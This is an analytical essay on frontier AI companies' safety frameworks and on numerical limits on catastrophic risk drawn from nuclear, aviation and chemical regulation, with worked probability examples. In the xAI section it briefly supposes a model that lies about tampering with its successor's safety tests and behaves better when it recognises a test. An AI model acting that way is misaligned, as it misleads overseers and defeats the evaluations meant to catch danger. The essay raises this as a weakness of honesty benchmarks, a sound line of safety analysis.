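OpenAI adds some detail in its Frontier Governance Framework, which says the company currently estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Its staff must therefore have some view of the probabilities, even if they express it as a tier. The company also records why it considers a model's risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that justification. The phrase "acceptable levels" cannot be checked, but a regulator could later check whether any of those conditions had occurred.

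OpenAI gives one example of a safety margin. When it could not rule out that a model had reached a capability threshold, it treated the model as if it had, even without direct evidence.

### The first Critical model

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. This triggered OpenAI's strictest rule, a promise to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

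OpenAI introduced stricter controls for work on Astra, such as isolated test environments and stronger protection for the model's weights, and paused only the internal activities that did not yet meet them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the company's latest models intended for deployment. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so, and was preparing to release it with stronger safeguards.

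Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads it. On a strict reading, a company that treats "cannot rule out" as "has reached" should have stopped all development of Astra on 7 August until it had a Critical standard in writing. OpenAI could reply that the new controls were that standard. The framework allows this reply because OpenAI specifies the safeguards that end the halt, and if it does so on the day it needs them, development doesn't have to stop.

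In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, with Astra possibly already at that level, OpenAI was still promising to revise it. The company disclosed the problem within a day of reaching its conclusion and slowed its training, so the threshold had some effect. But OpenAI used its judgement at the time to set the length and extent of the pause, and nobody could have worked them out from the policy's text.

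### Safety cases, grades and test scores

Google DeepMind requires a safety case before going ahead, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to release the model, since they can't simply point out that nobody has found a danger. But the argument still depends on how much risk the team considers acceptable. A reader who would have set that level ten times lower might find no mistake in the reasoning and still disagree that the risk is acceptable.

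Meta requires the risk to be graded moderate or lower. Staff can compare a model with the description of each grade, which is easier than deciding what "acceptable" means. But the grades aren't probabilities, so outsiders can't tell from the word "moderate" whether Meta would tolerate a one in 100 chance of a catastrophe.

xAI's criteria of 2025 were much more specific. One was a dishonesty rate of less than one in two on MASK, a test that puts a model under pressure to contradict what it believes. The other was an answer rate of less than one in 20 on restricted queries, which are requests for dangerous help that the model ought to refuse. (xAI issued a newer framework in June 2026, so these may no longer be its criteria.)

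The advantage of such criteria over the verbal standards is that a model can fail them even if the company's leaders are comfortable releasing it. For example, a model that lies in 60% of its answers on MASK has missed the target.

Unfortunately, the scores say little about the chance of a catastrophe. A model that answers one restricted query in 25 would pass. Suppose an attacker rewords the same request 50 times, and each version has an independent 4% chance of getting an answer. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

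1 − 0.96^50 ≈ 87%

Real attempts aren't independent, since a model might refuse every question about one topic and answer every question about another. That is no more reassuring, because an average over all queries doesn't show whether the few the model answered were about nerve agents or about information available in any library.

The answer rate also doesn't measure how much the model knows. A model with no useful knowledge of biology would fail if it answered every restricted query, even though its answers would endanger nobody. A model that could replace a leading weapons scientist would pass with a rate of 4%, and the useful answers it gave could be enough for an attack. To calculate risk from the rate, xAI would have needed estimates of the number of attackers, the quality of the answers and the other obstacles attackers face.

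The honesty criterion is even more loosely connected to catastrophe. It is lenient, since a model that lied in 49% of its answers would pass. The main problem, which a stricter limit would not solve, is that the most important lies may be rare. A model that lied only about whether it had tampered with its successor's safety tests could score almost perfectly on MASK. A capable model might also recognise the test and behave better than usual.

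### Anthropic's comparison with benefits

Anthropic no longer promises to keep risk below an acceptable level. In the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months, it says whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks and, if so, why.

A developer that weighs risks against benefits, rather than setting a limit, can accept any level of risk if the benefits are large enough. Suppose a model speeds up medical research enough to save 100,000 lives a year, but brings a 1% yearly chance of a disaster that kills five million people. The expected toll is 50,000 deaths a year, so the model would save more lives than it takes on average. A limit of one in 10,000 a year on such disasters would rule the model out, because its risk is 100 times higher. The simple comparison of lives also ignores who is at risk and who benefits, and the company making it earns money if it finds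 that the benefits outweigh the risks.

Setting a fixed limit also involves a judgement about benefits, because a developer that gave benefits no weight would set the limit at zero. Anthropic at least has to write its judgement down where employees and outsiders can criticise it.

The policy does not specify what happens if the benefits fail to justify the risks. Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing in cases that its specific commitments do not cover. Still, it would be strange for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve a model whose risks were unjustified according to their own report.

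The policy asks for an assessment of each threat and of overall risk, but it does not require the reports to give a probability. Anthropic has expressed such conclusions in words, as in its sabotage ratings of "likely to be mitigated" and "very low, but not fully negligible".

Anthropic applies stricter rules if it finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but justifies going ahead partly because other companies' models would pose much of that risk anyway. It then has to compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust both have to approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model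 poses a significant absolute risk, even if that model adds little to the total risk.

### Ten developers, each adding a little

How much risk a model adds depends on what the developer compares it with. Suppose ten developers release models one after another, each a little more useful to biological attackers than the last. Each developer has promised to add no more than three in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. Attackers always use the best model available.

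| Model | Added risk compared with the tools of 2021 | Added risk compared with models already released |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 |
| Second | 4 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 |
| Fifth | 10 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 |
| Tenth | 20 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 |

The second model already exceeds the limit if the baseline is fixed at 2021. If the baseline instead moves forward at each release, all ten models pass without anyone breaking a promise, even though the public ends up with an extra one in 500 chance of such an attack every year.

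The fixed baseline works badly if a developer ignores it. Suppose the tenth developer releases its model first. The other nine models are all less useful to an attacker, so releasing them adds no risk. Yet eight of them still exceed the limit when compared with the tools of 2021. Keeping those eight off the market would deprive users of their benefits without protecting anyone.

But when all the models are equally dangerous, a moving baseline attributes the risk to no developer. Suppose there are ten models, and any one of them is enough to allow an extra 20 attacks in 10,000 years. Withdrawing one model would not reduce the risk, because attackers could use another. Each developer can truthfully report that its marginal risk is zero, even though the ten models together add a risk of one in 500 a year.

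OpenAI uses both baselines at different stages. Its High threshold for biological and chemical weapons uses the fixed 2021 baseline. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk from other companies' models and what is publicly known about their safeguards. In some circumstances, OpenAI can therefore release a model with weaker safeguards because a rival's model is already available, even if its own model meets the High threshold.

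### When a rival has weaker safeguards

A clause on marginal risk allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements in an area of capability if another developer releases a High or Critical system in that area without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can rigorously confirm this. OpenAI must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support its claim that they are.

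The clause attracted criticism when OpenAI published it, as Fortune (2025) reported. The full clause is narrower than the short version Fortune quoted, in which OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements, which sounds like permission to do whatever the competition does. How much narrower depends on the condition that an adjustment must not "meaningfully" increase overall risk. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempts at misuse and a rival's stop 50%. If OpenAI only had to remain more protective than the rival, it could drop to 51%. The condition about overall risk prevents this, since many attackers might prefer OpenAI's model once it became easier to misuse. However, OpenAI assesses the risk itself, and "meaningfully", like "sufficiently", is undefined.

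The requirement to stay ahead of the other developer stops two companies from weakening their safeguards indefinitely in response to each other, because neither may have weaker safeguards than the other. But it allows both to weaken them down to the level of the least careful company in the market.

By contrast, Anthropic's current commitments about competitors mostly require it to do more. It promises to wait if it has a clear lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with highly capable models can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it also promises to match or exceed their overall safety, and to delay development and deployment until it does. If a single competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match that safeguard, but not necessarily a delay.

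Anthropic's promise to match safe competitors will probably rarely apply, because it requires strong evidence about every competitor that has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model. Such a model can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of a large, top-tier research team. One secretive company would prevent the commitment from taking effect. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

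### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Before version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic promised to reduce the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels regardless of what its competitors did. It now separates the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever other developers do from those it recommends to the whole industry. It recommends, for example, that developers make a strong argument that their models won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic aims to follow these recommendations but won't commit to doing so alone.

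Anthropic's main reason is that if one careful company paused, the least careful ones would set the pace, which it calls a collective action problem. It adds that it would lose its ability to do safety research, and that this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

In its announcement of the change, Anthropic added that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic took precautions in these cases, but such ambiguous evidence did little to persuade other companies or governments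 to act.

Some safeguards for later models might also be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes the highest security level in the report, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have technically kept its promises by defining the later safeguards loosely, but it decided that this would defeat their purpose.

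The collective action problem is real, but every developer can use it to argue that its own restraint would achieve nothing. If all ten companies in the example above accept this argument, none of them holds back, and each one's prediction about the others comes true. The argument also assumes that a pause would not change what anyone else does. A leading company that paused and explained why might persuade a government to act, which a Risk Report is less likely to do.

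*Anthropic's RSP v3.0* is an assessment by Williams and Freund for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. They were mainly worried that dropping the pause commitment would make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without becoming more transparent in return.

They were less alarmed than they might have been, partly because the old promise had always been less firm than it looked. The first version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this exception considerably, so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.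 Williams and Freund say Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could relax if others lacked them, and now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not lower any safeguards already in place.

People disagree about how strong the earlier commitment was. Many understood it as binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them. Some have lost trust in its other promises as a result.

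Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more positive. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise, pause when necessary and fall behind. It could keep the promise but use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and publish more about its risks. They prefer the last option because an honest account of what a company will do is better than a commitment it won't follow.

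That is a good argument against a promise nobody expects a company to keep, but Anthropic could have replaced the old limit with a looser one that it would follow whatever its rivals did. For example, it could have promised to stop if it estimated that its models had a 1 in 100 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. That limit would allow far more risk than most people would accept, and the probability would be hard to estimate. But unlike a comparison of risks and benefits, it would set a maximum level of risk.

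Williams and Freund also wanted more unconditional commitments of a different kind, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval before Anthropic deploys models above a certain level. They pointed out that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work, because the policy requires outside review of Risk Reports only in narrow circumstances. They also argued that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since circulated its draft federal bill, which critics consider too weak.

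### Limits on capability

In late 2026 the leading companies began to discuss another kind of shared limit, on how capable models may become. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each one.

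OpenAI suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of eight, and a better model would score lower. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and that no company cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

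*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's reply of 4 December, publishes the company's loss figures and offers to work on shared measures. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that companies must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. But he argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable, because it reflects only the first stage of training and not the reinforcement learning that follows. He adds that loss is easy to game, and that a limit on it would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning and could be met even as their models became much better at hacking.

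Loss, like compute, is far easier to measure than the probability of a pandemic, and a company can calculate it without guessing how many attackers exist. But nobody knows what level of loss or compute corresponds to a one in 10,000 chance of 1,000 deaths, so someone would have to choose the limits on other grounds.

Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This criticism is fair if each company may decide for itself when its safeguards are "sufficient", the standard OpenAI already applies to its own models. But if companies agree on the figures in advance and an outsider checks them, the criticism is too harsh, because a company that had not met the conditions would have to stop at a known point.

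## Numerical limits on risk: other industries, proposals for AI and the problem of estimation

Regulators of nuclear power, aircraft and chemical plants have used numerical limits on catastrophic risk for decades. Several researchers want AI developers to adopt similar limits, and since 2025 a few groups have tried to produce the risk estimates these would require.

### Nuclear reactors

The American nuclear industry's first limit on risk was in words, much like those of AI developers today. In 1954 Congress required "adequate protection" of the public and left regulators to decide what that meant. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), nobody had a method for estimating the risk of a reactor accident numerically until the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. After the accident at Three Mile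 Island in 1979, two official inquiries urged the NRC to explain its safety objectives more clearly. The NRC held two workshops, published draft goals for comment in 1982, adopted a revised version for a two-year trial in 1983 and issued the final policy in 1986.

The 1983 goals limit the risk from a plant to a fraction of the risks its neighbours already face. The chance that a reactor accident promptly kills an average person living within a mile should be at most 0.1% of that person's chance of dying in all other accidents. If the ordinary chance of accidental death is five in 10,000 a year, the plant may add at most five in 10 million. A second goal applies the same 0.1% limit to cancer deaths among people within 50 miles. The 1982 draft also included a guideline that the chance of a large-scale core melt should be less than one in 10,000 per year of reactor operation.

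These goals don't set a stricter limit for accidents with more victims. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee proposed giving large accidents extra weight, using a "risk aversion coefficient" of 1.2 for early deaths. If the coefficient is an exponent, an accident that killed 1,000 people at once would have counted as 1,000^1.2, or about 4,000 deaths. The NRC left this weighting out of the goals it published in 1982 and 1983. It also told its staff to use the numbers to aid professional judgement, not to replace it.

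### Aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants any failure that would prevent an aeroplane from continuing to fly and landing safely to have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) expresses this standard in words, describing an "extremely improbable" failure as one that nobody expects to happen during the combined working life of all aeroplanes of a given type.

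Unlike the limits proposed for AI, this number came from an accident record. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that about 10% of accidents were attributable to aircraft systems, or four accidents in every 10 million flight hours. Regulators aimed to reduce that to fewer than one. They assumed that a large aircraft has 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, and divided the target by 100.

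Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour applies to each type of failure, but Campos and colleagues treat it as a limit on catastrophic accidents overall, equivalent to one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. If all 100 types of failure were exactly at the limit, an aircraft would have a fatal accident about once every 1,140 years of continuous flying. An AI developer could create the same confusion by promising to keep the risk from each of 100 routes to catastrophe below one in 10,000 a year, which would allow a total risk of about one in 100 a year.

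Even in aviation, which has excellent statistics, the FAA does not require a probability estimate for every risk. Under its *System Design and Analysis* (2024), manufacturers need not estimate the probability of failures in certain emergency exit and evacuation equipment, because too many things can lead to an evacuation. The FAA instead requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability.

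### Fifty deaths in 5,000 years

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the accident is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. California's law sets a threshold of almost the same number of victims but doesn't specify a frequency.

The criterion applies to a single site. If each of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites were exactly at the limit, the country would expect such an accident every three or four years. HSE once estimated that about 50 of the sites exceeded the limit.

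A site above the limit does not always have to close. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* divides risks into three regions. If a risk is intolerable, the operator must reduce it almost regardless of cost. If it is broadly acceptable, following established good practice may be enough. In between, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which usually means adding safeguards until their cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Critics say this principle is vague and can hold back innovation. Zhang's *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the NRC proposed dropping its similar requirement for radiation in the United States.

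HSE's criterion covers accidents of 50 deaths or more, but people usually want larger accidents to be rarer. An F-N curve shows this with the number of deaths, N, on the horizontal axis and F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, on the vertical axis. Both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step multiplies the value by the same amount.

A hypothetical chemical plant has three possible accidents. The first would kill 60 people and has a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year. The second would kill 200, with a yearly chance of one in 50,000, and the third would kill 1,000, with a yearly chance of one in 200,000. All three would kill at least 50 people, so F for 50 deaths is the sum of their yearly chances, one in 8,000. Only the second and third would kill at least 200, so F for 200 deaths is one in 40,000.

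To judge the plant, a regulator draws a limit line through HSE's point and chooses its slope:

F(N) = (1/5,000) × (50/N)^a

An accident 20 times as large must be 20 times as rare if a = 1 (a slope of −1), and 400 times as rare if a = 2 (a slope of −2).

| Deaths, N | Plant's frequency of N or more deaths per year | Limit with slope −1 | Limit with slope −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
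| 200 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 80,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |

The plant passes with a slope of −1 and fails with a slope of −2, even though both lines start from the same criterion. A slope of −1 allows the same expected deaths, about 0.023 a year, from accidents that kill 50 to 500 people as from those that kill 500 to 5,000. A slope of −2 allows only a tenth as many from the larger accidents as from the smaller ones. TÜV's *Societal risk criteria* explains that a steep line favours designs that cannot kill large numbers of people.

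Regulators differ widely on how often a deadly accident is acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year. For the transport of dangerous substances, a British regulator treats such an accident as unacceptable only above one in 10,000 a year, ten times the frequency given by the slope of −1 in the table. A Swiss regulator's limit for such an accident at fixed installations and in tunnels is one in a billion a year.

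### From 50 deaths to extinction

The same formula gives a frequency for each severity figure in AI policies. The calculations again use 2,000 for OpenAI's "thousands" and count all victims as deaths, although the California and OpenAI thresholds also include serious injuries.

| Deaths | Where the figure comes from | Tolerable yearly frequency, slope −1 | Tolerable yearly frequency, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
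| 50 | California and New York laws | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 2,000 | OpenAI, 2025 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 8 million |
| 10,000 | *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 200 million |
| 10 million | Bostrom and Ćirković | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 200 trillion |
| 8 billion | Human extinction | 1 in 800 billion | 1 in 128 quintillion |

With a shared line, developers could choose different severity figures, each paired with a frequency, and still accept the same level of risk. If the line has a slope of −1, a limit of one in 5,000 on events with 50 deaths is as strict as a limit of one in 200,000 on events with 2,000 deaths.

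The limits in the bottom rows come only from arithmetic. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, so a limit of one in 800 billion on extinction is about 8,000 times lower than the yearly chance of such an impact. No evidence about an AI model could show that it met this limit. The choice of slope matters more than anything else, changing the limit by a factor of 20 at 1,000 deaths, 200 at 10,000 and 160 million at extinction. A line based on deaths also gives no extra weight to a loss that humanity cannot recover from.

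The extrapolation seems to become useless at around 10,000 deaths, though the exact point is hard to identify. Regulators have set limits for up to 1,000 deaths, which can be compared with the extrapolated results. At 10 million deaths, the result depends almost entirely on an exponent chosen for industrial accidents.

### Russell's limit on extinction

In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, reasons that if one in ten million a year is an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous.

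Those multiples correspond to a risk of about one in 1,000 a year. The same article reports that the chief executives of Google and Anthropic put the chance that AI causes catastrophic harm to humanity at 10% and 25%, but gives no time period. A 10% chance spread over a century is about one in 1,000 a year, so Russell may have made a similar calculation.

Russell's starting figure for meltdowns is 1,000 times stricter than the NRC's 1982 guideline of one core melt in 10,000 years of operation. He then treats extinction as 10 to 100 times less acceptable than a meltdown. If he had started from the NRC's guideline instead, his limit on extinction would be between one in 100,000 and one in a million. But a factor of only 10 to 100 looks lenient, because a meltdown may kill nobody.

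The exact limit hardly affects his conclusion. A risk of one in 1,000 a year would still be 100 times a limit of one in 100,000. Rejecting the conclusion would require arguing that the chief executives' estimates are far too high, which is possible, since they are personal guesses. Russell has also asked governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence, according to NDTV.

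### Three proposals for AI developers

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that AI developers mostly use capabilities as a stand-in for risk. Koessler and colleagues would keep this practice but base it on a stated risk threshold. A developer would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would push risk above that level, and mainly test for those.

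For example, a hypothetical developer decides that a model may add no more than one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. It assumes that 20 groups a year attempt such an attack and that each has a one in a million chance of succeeding without the model. If a model that answers laboratory questions doubles each group's chance, it adds one in 50,000 to the yearly risk, which is within the limit. If a model that can also diagnose failed experiments makes each group ten times as likely to succeed, it adds about one in 5,600, which exceeds the limit. The developer should therefore set its capability threshold at the ability to diagnose failed experiments.

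The result depends on assumptions that no test of the model can check. With 200 groups instead of 20, even the weaker model would exceed the limit. This is why Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. If an estimate exceeded the threshold, for example, the developer might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. The NRC took much the same position on its own goals.

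They found that regulators choose an acceptable level of risk in three main ways. Some look at the risks people already accept, such as driving. Few do a systematic cost-benefit analysis. Most seem to copy other regulators, which may be how one in a million per year became a common limit on one person's risk of death. Copying is harder for AI because its benefits may not resemble those of any other industry. Maritime regulators borrowed a ratio of risk to benefit from aviation and used company revenue to measure the benefit, but a scientific discovery made with AI might produce little revenue for the developer.

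SaferAI, the organisation behind the framework by Campos and colleagues, proposes a firmer commitment. A developer would set a level of risk that it promises not to exceed, then translate that level into pairs of measurements. Each pair combines a key risk indicator, such as a model's score on a hacking test, with a key control indicator, such as the share of malicious requests that the safeguards stop. Whenever the risk indicator passes a set value, the control indicator would have to reach a corresponding one.

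The developer would survey experts to find the matching values. Campos and colleagues suggest asking them which hacking task a model would have to complete before a criminal group became 10 percentage points more likely to get malware into an S&P 500 company. The developer could do most of this work before training finishes, so it need not delay a release. A developer whose tolerance differed significantly from the norms of other industries would have to justify the difference.

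Raman and colleagues, at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, focus on what to do when the estimates are poor. They advocate "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety. For a model with published weights, they suggest a threshold about halfway to the ability of a human expert, because the developer can't withdraw the model later. They would also ignore safeguards when setting some thresholds, because users could bypass virtually all of them when the paper appeared in early 2025.

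They say a developer with an uncertain estimate can check whether the average estimate is below the limit or, more strictly, whether the top of the plausible range is. If the limit is one in 10,000 and the range runs from one in a million to one in 1,000, the model fails the stricter test and may well fail the other. Suppose the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and the range covers the middle 90% of it. The middle estimate is then about one in 32,000, which is below the limit, but the average is about one in 3,500 because the few high possibilities pull it up. A developer that reported only the middle estimate would seem to comply, even though the average estimate was almost three times the limit.

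Raman and colleagues say that a range overlapping the limit should prompt more work with a larger sample. A larger sample would help in an experiment on how much a model improves people's laboratory work, but not much if the uncertainty was about how many terrorists will attempt an attack.

### The case for stating a number

The argument for a published numerical limit rests on four premises:

1. A developer that releases a model accepts some risk on behalf of other people.
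2. The developer can say roughly how much risk it accepts, as a probability and a size of harm.
3. A limit stated in advance is easier to criticise, and harder to loosen after the test results arrive.
4. Estimates of risk are good enough to compare with the limit.

If all four are true, a developer should publish a risk limit and stop when its estimate exceeds that limit. Releasing a model clearly involves accepting some risk, and the EU's code of practice already relies on the benefit of deciding in advance. Koessler and colleagues add that measuring different dangers in the same unit helps a developer divide its safety budget sensibly. If biological misuse carries ten times the expected deaths of a cyberattack on hospitals, the developer can see that before it assigns its staff.

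Most objections concern the quality of the estimates. Aviation regulators could count crashes, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to count. The nuclear industry offers a partial answer, because its engineers broke a rare event, the meltdown, into steps and estimated the probability of each. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses structured expert judgement, and proposes the same for AI. But reactor engineers could test parts such as pumps and valves, while nobody can run repeated trials to measure how often a terrorist group gives up.

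An attacker also differs from a pump in trying to defeat the safety system, and will look for the weakest safeguard. The NRC left sabotage out of its 1983 goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk, and said it would do everything necessary to keep that risk low. The difficulty of measuring risk from attackers is a serious problem for AI, because misuse is one of the main dangers and risk limits that left it out would lose much of their purpose. Where developers can't estimate a probability, they could set requirements for safeguards, as the FAA does for evacuation equipment. Cybersecurity researchers have had some success including attackers in their models, partly because cybercrime is common enough to study.

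A number can also make a risk seem better understood than it is, and a strict limit gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate. Estimates made by multiplying the probabilities of several steps are easy to manipulate. If an analyst gives each step of a five-step attack a 20% chance of success, the attack has a one in 3,125 chance of succeeding. Giving each step a 10% chance, which may be just as easy to defend, lowers that to one in 100,000. Koessler and colleagues suggest using a different assessor for each step, so that nobody can adjust the steps to reach a desired result, and having regulators check the final estimate. These measures would help against dishonesty, but honest assessors could still all be wrong.

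The last objection is that companies have no right to choose the limit, because a company that earns money from a model is a poor judge of how much danger the public should accept. Koessler and colleagues agree with SaferAI that regulators should ultimately set it. Until they do, companies set a limit in practice with every release, so asking them to publish it gives them no new power. A published figure might become the standard merely because it came first. The NRC's process, with workshops, public comment and a trial period, is a good model for avoiding this.

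These objections apply much more strongly to using a numerical limit to decide automatically whether to release a model than to publishing the limit. A developer can honestly say that it would not knowingly accept more than a one in 10,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths, even if it can't prove that it is below that level. The public would then know what the developer is aiming for, and employees could cite the limit if an internal estimate came out at one in 500.

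### What risk models have achieved

Cybersecurity has the most developed risk models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) covers nine kinds of attack, and a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the method. For each kind of attack, the researchers estimate how many attackers there are, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage a successful attack does. They make these estimates first for a world with little or no AI and then for attackers who use a model with a given score on certain tests.

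A computer then runs the calculation many times, drawing each input at random from its plausible range (a Monte Carlo simulation). The output is a range of possible damage instead of a single figure.

The weak point is the step from a test score to an attacker's chance of success. For one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect in a Delphi study (a structured survey that combines expert judgements). For the other eight, the researchers experimented with using language models to make the estimates, and one expert looked for implausible answers. This produces estimates quickly, but most of them come from the same kind of system whose risks are being estimated.

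In July 2026, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, used this approach to compare companies' capability thresholds with the $1 billion in California's law. For each type of attack, they multiply three quantities:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

The harm that AI adds is the total harm minus the harm that would occur without AI. One baseline for cybercrime is an estimate that it costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Reported losses are far lower. The FBI received 859,532 complaints in 2024, with losses of $16.6 billion.

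A simulated 32-step attack on a company's network provides evidence of what models can do. No model released before 2026 completed it. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview later did so in six of ten. Ten attempts is a small sample, so GPT-5.5's true success rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Models also do better with a larger computing budget, and the researchers saw no sign of a plateau.

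The calculation suggests that to limit the extra harm from a model at the level of Mythos Preview to $1 billion a year, the developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release would give them. This implies that a public release would cause roughly $67 billion of extra harm a year.

This is a useful first attempt, but Anterola and colleagues chose many of the inputs themselves and describe them as illustrative. They also acknowledge that the comparison with California's figure is loose, because their total adds up many crimes over a year, while the law counts only single incidents.

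Their proposed threshold, which doesn't depend on the dollar calculation, is that developers should add safeguards when a model's rate of completing the simulated attack is distinguishable from zero. They define this as a confidence interval whose lower end is above zero, and intend it to prevent one lucky attempt from triggering the rule. But with the type of interval they chose, the lower end is above zero whenever the model succeeds even once. A model with a 5% success rate would have a 40% chance of triggering the rule in ten attempts and a 99% chance in 100. The threshold would therefore depend heavily on the number of attempts, which they want to fix in advance.

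Anterola and colleagues applied the same structure to biological weapons and concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a number. For automated AI research, instead of using expected harm, they proposed a threshold based on whether a model breaks the trend in the rate of AI progress. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026) found that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" were still too imprecise to enforce consistently.

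### Estimates compared with limits

The uncertainty in these estimates is large, but the disagreement about limits is larger.

| Quantity | Low end | High end | High end divided by low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of cybercrime | $100 billion | $1 trillion | 10 |
| GPT-5.5's chance of completing the simulated attack | 3% | 56% | About 20 |
| Acceptable yearly frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths, across regulators | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 1 million | 100,000 |
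| Tolerable yearly frequency of extinction, from the two slopes | 1 in 128 quintillion | 1 in 800 billion | 160 million |

The cyber ranges leave out some of the uncertainty, because nobody has put an interval around the inputs that Anterola and colleagues chose. Even so, a wide range prevents a decision only if it includes the limit. Based on the low and high figures for the cost of cybercrime, a public release of a capable hacking model would add between $13 billion and $133 billion of harm a year. The whole range is above the $1 billion limit, so the tenfold uncertainty doesn't affect whether the release would exceed it.

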